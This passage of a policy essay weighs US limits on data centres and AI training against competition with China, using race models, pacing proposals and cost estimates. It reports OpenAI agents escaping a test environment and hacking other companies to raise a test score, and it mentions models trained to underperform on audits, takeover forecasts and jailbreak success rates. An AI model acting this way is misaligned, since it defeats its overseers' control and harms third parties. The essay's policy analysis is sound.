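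There are two good objections to this reply. Smuggling already supplies about a third of China's computing power, and presidents have changed the rules on chip sales several times. If the United States relies on the controls while it holds back for three years, they must survive at least one election and constant lobbying. Chinese companies may also be learning to manage without Nvidia. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If the claim is true, Chinese chips can train large models, but China may still be unable to make enough of them to catch up.

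### Copying the leader

China can also gain from American models directly. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that distillation, which can involve asking a rival's model millions of questions, lets companies copy a significant part of the training process at almost no cost. Someone who stole a model's files would get the results of all its training.

If Chinese developers depend heavily on copying, American progress speeds up China too. If American companies slowed down, China would have less to copy, and the lag might stay at around seven months. Better security at AI companies might also protect the lead more than extra data centres would, since thieves could steal a model no matter how many chips had trained it.

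But copying doesn't remove the need for chips. McGuire points out that distillation covers only part of the training, and that Kimi K3 is too large to run on a laptop, so most users need cloud computers with American chips. McGuire concludes that China is becoming more dependent on American technology. Chinese developers also do original work, though, and nobody knows how much progress they would make without a stronger model to learn from. A long American pause would be risky if it relied on China stopping too.

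### Adoption and revenue

Donald Kimball argues in *A data center moratorium would be a gift to China* that global adoption is arguably more important than having the best model. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) also says the contest has widened beyond compute and models to include how well each country's government and economy cope with AI. China has more than 700 million AI users, according to China Money Network, and its government wants AI in every part of the economy.

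On this view, a short lead in frontier models matters less, which weakens the case against a cap on training. But the same view strengthens the case against a national halt to data centre building, because running models for millions of users takes a lot of compute. If American companies couldn't add more, they would have to raise prices or turn customers away, and some would switch to Chinese models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was already cheaper to use than a comparable small American model on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs.

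Chinese AI companies have so far had trouble making money from their users. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn combined. Low revenue could limit how many chips they can afford, though state funding may make up some of the shortfall.

### What China wants, and whether its lead would be worse

Some critics think "race" is the wrong word for what China is doing. Chinese experts quoted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reject what they call a zero-sum mindset and want major economies to coordinate on AI. The article appeared in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately intend. The leaders' own worries about AI are better evidence. China's state security minister warned in September 2026 that AI could threaten the country's political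 system and help hackers, ABC News reported.

The Chinese government's 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and a new state fund of about $138 billion invests in AI, chips and quantum computing, according to King's College London. China's main aim may be economic growth and independence from American suppliers, but it could take the lead while pursuing either. The competition argument depends only on China continuing to develop AI, which it probably would. But China's leaders seem concerned enough about AI to make an agreement worth exploring.

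The fourth premise is the hardest to test. Chinese models do have weaker safeguards. NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, found that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, against 8% for American models. It also repeated false or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. In 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help build software exploits in ten test tasks, and answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. If such a model became the most capable in the world, anyone could download it and use it for attacks that existing defences were not built to stop.

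But these tests compare how companies design their products, and they are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do with a lead. The weaker safeguards are a danger even while China is behind, because a six-month-old open-weight model can still help an attacker. The strongest reason to fear a Chinese lead is that an authoritarian government might use it against its own people and other countries, with no court or election to stop it.

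Even someone who accepts all of this has to weigh it against what a particular limit would prevent. Saving households $24 a year would clearly not be worth Chinese dominance, if that were really the choice. But staying ahead of China would be a poor reason to reject a limit that prevented an AI catastrophe harming Americans and Chinese alike.

### Which measures the argument applies to

The argument has almost no force against Virginia's electricity tax, the end of sales-tax exemptions or New York's pause, because none of them noticeably changes the national total. It is even weaker against grid rules that make data centres pay for upgrades, since those rules may get serious projects connected sooner. A tax on computing would have to be very high to matter: by the earlier formula for delay, it would take a rate of about 62% to set companies back seven months, roughly the American lead in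 models.

Local refusals are harder to judge because each one is tiny but there are hundreds of them, and nobody is responsible for their combined effect. If developers start to run out of places to build, the argument about losing the lead to China will apply to the refusals as a whole, though not to any single one. A federal government worried about China could help willing towns connect new sites quickly, without overriding those that refuse.

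The argument is much stronger against an open-ended national halt like the one in Sanders's bill. A one-year halt would leave the United States well ahead in compute, but after three to five years the lead could be gone. The bill's export clause makes that less likely by keeping American chips out of China. A national halt without such a clause would be far riskier, because chipmakers would need other buyers and China has the electricity to run the chips.

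A training cap that bound only American companies would be the limit most open to the objection that it hands China the lead. It would take effect at once, and companies could not get around it by moving chips from other work. America's lead in models is also shorter than its lead in compute. If China accepted the same cap and inspectors could check that it complied, the objection would no longer apply, because neither country would be holding back alone.

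## Does slowing one country make AI safer, and what does it cost?

A limit on American AI development might be worth losing part of the country's lead over China if it made a catastrophe much less likely. It would do that only if people used the extra time well and a less careful developer did not finish first.

### What supporters want the time for

Supporters of a slowdown mostly want time for research on controlling AI. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. The breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, who runs the company, later said that developers may have to slow down so society has time to "harden" against new capabilities.

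A week later, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Willison, 2026). They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI has also said that the world may need to pace AI at some point, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

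Some forecasts became much more urgent in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They rely on an estimate from METR, which tests AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

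Other evidence is mixed. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote when asked to do open-ended AI research. But the Institute for Progress (IFP) describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers with similar time achieved 23%. The 2027 forecast is plausible enough to make preparation urgent, though it is far from certain.

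Supporters also want time for Congress to pass laws and for the public to have a say. In October 2025 scientists, politicians and celebrities called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity) until it is reliably safe and controllable. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the public generally agreed in a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI. Agreeing with such a statement is easy, so the poll is weak evidence of how many people would accept lost jobs or higher prices in exchange for a ban.

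### A race between two teams

If careful developers slow down, the least cautious one may determine the outcome, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a simple model of this problem. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

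score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the team's safety level is *s*, the AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. Enmity is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

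Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, the follower's is 0.5, both teams know this, and enmity is 1. With no rival, the leader would take every precaution. But the follower can score 0.5 by taking no precautions, so the leader can win only by lowering its safety level to about 0.3. The chance of disaster is then 70%. The table shows the leader's other choices, assuming the follower sees the choice and takes only as much risk as it needs to win.

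| Leader's safety | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Leader | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.3 | Leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | Follower | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.7 | Follower | 0.4 | 60% |

Holding back lowers the risk as long as the leader still wins. If the leader holds back further, the follower wins with a safety level 0.3 below the leader's, and the risk stays above 70% until the leader's level passes 0.6. A leader could therefore make the world safer by holding back so much that its rival could win without hurrying. This is an unattractive strategy, and a real follower might sacrifice more safety than it needed to because it wouldn't know how careful the leader was being.

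In general, the leader can keep a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to 1. If enmity fell to 0.5, the leader in the example could keep a level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%. The follower could still win by cutting its own safety level below 0.3, but would do at least as well by letting the leader win. By this formula, halving the hostility between the United States and China would reduce the risk as much as doubling the American lead.

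Knowing more about rivals can also increase the danger. If enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster with two teams is 50% when neither knows how capable either team is, and 67% when both know how capable both teams are. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%.

The model also implies that a country that values a rival's success at half its own should hold back, and accept losing, whenever doing so more than doubles the chance of avoiding disaster. A country that considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster should never hold back. Supporters of racing often describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply in *Against racing to AGI* that racing raises the risk for the country that races and makes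 its opponents more likely to race too.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Participants who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. If governments behave the same way, a leader that slows a little might make its rival more cautious, but a leader that falls behind might abandon its own precautions.

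In the 2013 model only the winner can cause a disaster, but Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that any developer can. In Gan's example, three companies each put half their compute into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one company almost stops, the others reduce their share only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If one rule binds all three, the risk falls to 6%. A national law could bind every American company, but Gan leaves out foreign rivals, so the 6% is too optimistic for a country acting alone.

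### Spending a lead on safety

A country that is ahead can slow down and use the time for safety research until its rival has nearly caught up. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals, estimates in *How to pace the US frontier* that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. That is longer than the current American lead in models, because Chinese companies would have less to copy.

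In an example from the AI Futures Project, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything, and there is a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The group thinks this chance could fall to about 40%, with the United States still ahead, if independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. These numbers are judgements about systems that don't exist yet. Gan gets a similar result, 47%, for a common rule that delays the end of this period by at most a year, but this isn't independent support because Gan fitted the model to the AI Futures Project's figures.

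Both results also depend on steady progress in safety research. In Gan's model, if researchers learn nothing about safety, slowing down increases the risk because the world spends more months exposed to dangerous systems. Someone who thinks the important safety problems can be solved only with more capable models therefore has a consistent reason to oppose an early slowdown.

A country could also waste the time it gains by slowing down. Companies might secretly keep improving their models, or put all their spare chips into serving customers. The AI Futures Project suggests making them use, for example, 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% to make models more capable. Officials would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of any work they count as safety research. A company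 that disguised capability research as safety work would then be giving it to its competitors. The limit on capability research matters. In Gan's model, when every company's safety share rises to 25% without a limit on speed, companies race faster and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%.

The AI Futures Project thinks extra months are most valuable late in AI development, when the danger is greatest and AI can help with safety research. Its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing would do much good now. A halt to data-centre construction would start shrinking the country's lead immediately, without requiring any company to do more safety research. It could also raise the price of the chips that safety researchers need.

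### The jump when a pause ends

If governments stopped data-centre construction for a year, researchers would keep improving their methods and factories would keep making chips. Companies could store those chips, and the AI Futures Project compares such unused compute to "dry tinder". AI could then advance very quickly once the halt ended, leaving people less time to study each new level of capability.

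Gan's equations give a rough idea of the size of this effect. In the calibrated version,

speed of progress = research productivity × √(compute used for research)

Research productivity rises tenfold over the 18-month period as AI gets better at AI research, and compute doubles every six months. Gan doesn't model a construction halt, but we can apply the same equation to a halt that freezes every developer's compute from the start of the period.

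| What happens to construction | Length of the period |
|---|---|
| No halt | 18 months |
| One-year halt, then companies install all the stored chips at once | 20 months |
| One-year halt, then growth resumes from the old level | 25 months |
| Halt throughout | 32 months |

If companies store chips during the year-long halt, it delays the end of the period by only about two months, rather than seven, and compute quadruples overnight when the halt ends. A real construction halt in every country would probably fall between these cases, because stored chips need buildings and power before they can be used. The objection applies more strongly to a halt to training, because the chips would already be running in finished data centres. It also applies more strongly to a construction halt in one country, because companies could install some of the chips abroad.

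Supporters of a halt can reply that the jump in AI capabilities when it ends would at worst take AI to roughly where it would have been anyway, and that people would keep the safety knowledge they had gained. A government could also lift the limits in steps. The research limits that Scher and colleagues propose would reduce the progress that accumulates during the halt.

An international agreement would be harder to end safely, because unused chips could accumulate for years. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. To keep progress reversible, the plan includes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", according to *A short summary of AI 2040*. As the name suggests, each side could destroy the other's computers if the deal collapsed. That might deter cheating, but it could also turn a dispute over compliance into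 armed conflict.

### Acting alone, on a condition or by agreement

| | Alone | On a condition | By agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time gained | About a year, by the AI Futures Project's estimate | Depends on when the condition is met and who slows down | Years, possibly decades |
| What inspectors must check | How companies at home use their chips | Whether AI has reached a dangerous level | How chips are used in every participating country, and whether any are hidden |
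| Main weakness | Rivals continue | Officials may notice the danger too late | Rivals must agree and trust the inspections |

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose a slowdown at home with almost no preparation. The government could order companies to use all their compute to serve customers, which would stop them training new models. Auditors with the same access as employees would check compliance, and the government would protect whistleblowers. Satellites could verify that construction had stopped, but not training.

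IFP prefers a conditional approach, in which the government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and chips into safety work or useful applications. This plan does little harm if the danger never appears, and people who disagree about how likely the danger is can still agree on a threshold. But it works only if auditors can test models that companies haven't released. Companies might also train their models to do badly on those tests, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this.

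No such trigger exists yet. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on superintelligence, promising internal controls and outside audits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development, as Gan points out.

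An agreement with China could gain far more time, but governments would need stronger evidence that the other side was complying. The AI Futures Project proposes devices that monitor data-centre networks and measures to prevent countries from building up hidden computing power. Without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips to prove that it wasn't training AI models. IFP proposes starting now by building one fully verifiable data centre and having intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing.

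The agreement in *AI 2040* would also require companies to publish their algorithms. In Gan's model, publishing everything immediately slows companies as much as a common rule does, because no company can get ahead. But publication would help any country that stayed outside the agreement, so it makes more sense for a group that includes China than for the United States alone.

### What a delay would cost

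IFP warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases, but it doesn't estimate by how much. The most direct cost is lost investment. Spending on data centres and their hardware was 1.4% of American output in early 2026, so a national halt could cause a noticeable downturn. That figure overstates the direct loss, because much of the hardware is imported. Some of the money and workers would also move to other projects, though not immediately.

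Delaying the growth that AI brings could cost much more. If AI would add one percentage point to annual growth, a one-year delay would leave the economy about 1% smaller than otherwise in every later year. If a catastrophe would destroy all future output, the delay would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point to be worth its cost. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of that chance are 5% to 10%. At 5%, the delay would have to remove about a fifth of the risk.

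If AI would add ten points a year instead, the delay would have to cut the risk by about nine points, which is almost all of the risk at the top of that range. So people who expect enormous benefits from AI can reasonably demand more evidence of danger. But many of them also expect greater danger, and the calculation counts only output, while most people would value their lives much more highly. A slowdown also need not stop growth. Rodriguez and Cox say growth still roughly doubles every year in *AI 2040*, but the people who wrote that scenario want the slowdown.

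Local losses are easier to predict. Most data-centre jobs are in construction, as at the planned Paducah campus, so a halt to new construction would mainly hurt building workers, and quickly. It would mainly put future tax revenue at risk, because it would not close the data centres that already pay tax in places like Loudoun County. Their tax payments could still fall over time if owners were also forbidden to replace ageing servers.

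How much a slowdown would harm patients depends on what delays new treatments. Kapoor and colleagues note that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. If researchers already have more promising drugs than they can test, a year's delay in AI would do patients little harm. But if only a more capable AI could find a particular drug, patients would get it a year later, however long the trials took. Faster trials would help in both cases, and governments could work on speeding them up during a slowdown.

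How much a country loses also depends on the kind of limit. A ban on new data centres holds back hospitals and universities that want to use existing models, as well as companies that train new ones. IFP objects to such bans for this reason. A rule that shifts compute from training models to serving customers would keep more of the benefits, but it would require much closer inspection of AI companies.

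### Reforming institutions and building resilience

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving fast but think that people and organisations will adapt more slowly, which will limit how soon AI changes society. They reject both the belief that superintelligence will quickly remake society and the wish to preserve existing institutions as they are. They accept that slowing down can "buy valuable time", but would put more effort into reforming institutions and making society more resilient, for example by finding ways to test drugs faster.

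Resilience has a practical advantage over a slowdown in one country because better defences help wherever a dangerous model comes from. IFP recommends more investment in cybersecurity and protection against biological attacks. But such defences take years to build, so people who favour them may also want the time a slowdown would provide.

The argument from slow adoption is weakest when an AI company loses control of its own systems. A hospital may take years to adopt a new system, but nobody had to adopt OpenAI's agents before they attacked other companies in July. Stronger defences at those companies might have stopped the attack, while a halt to new data centres would have left the agents running on the chips OpenAI already had.
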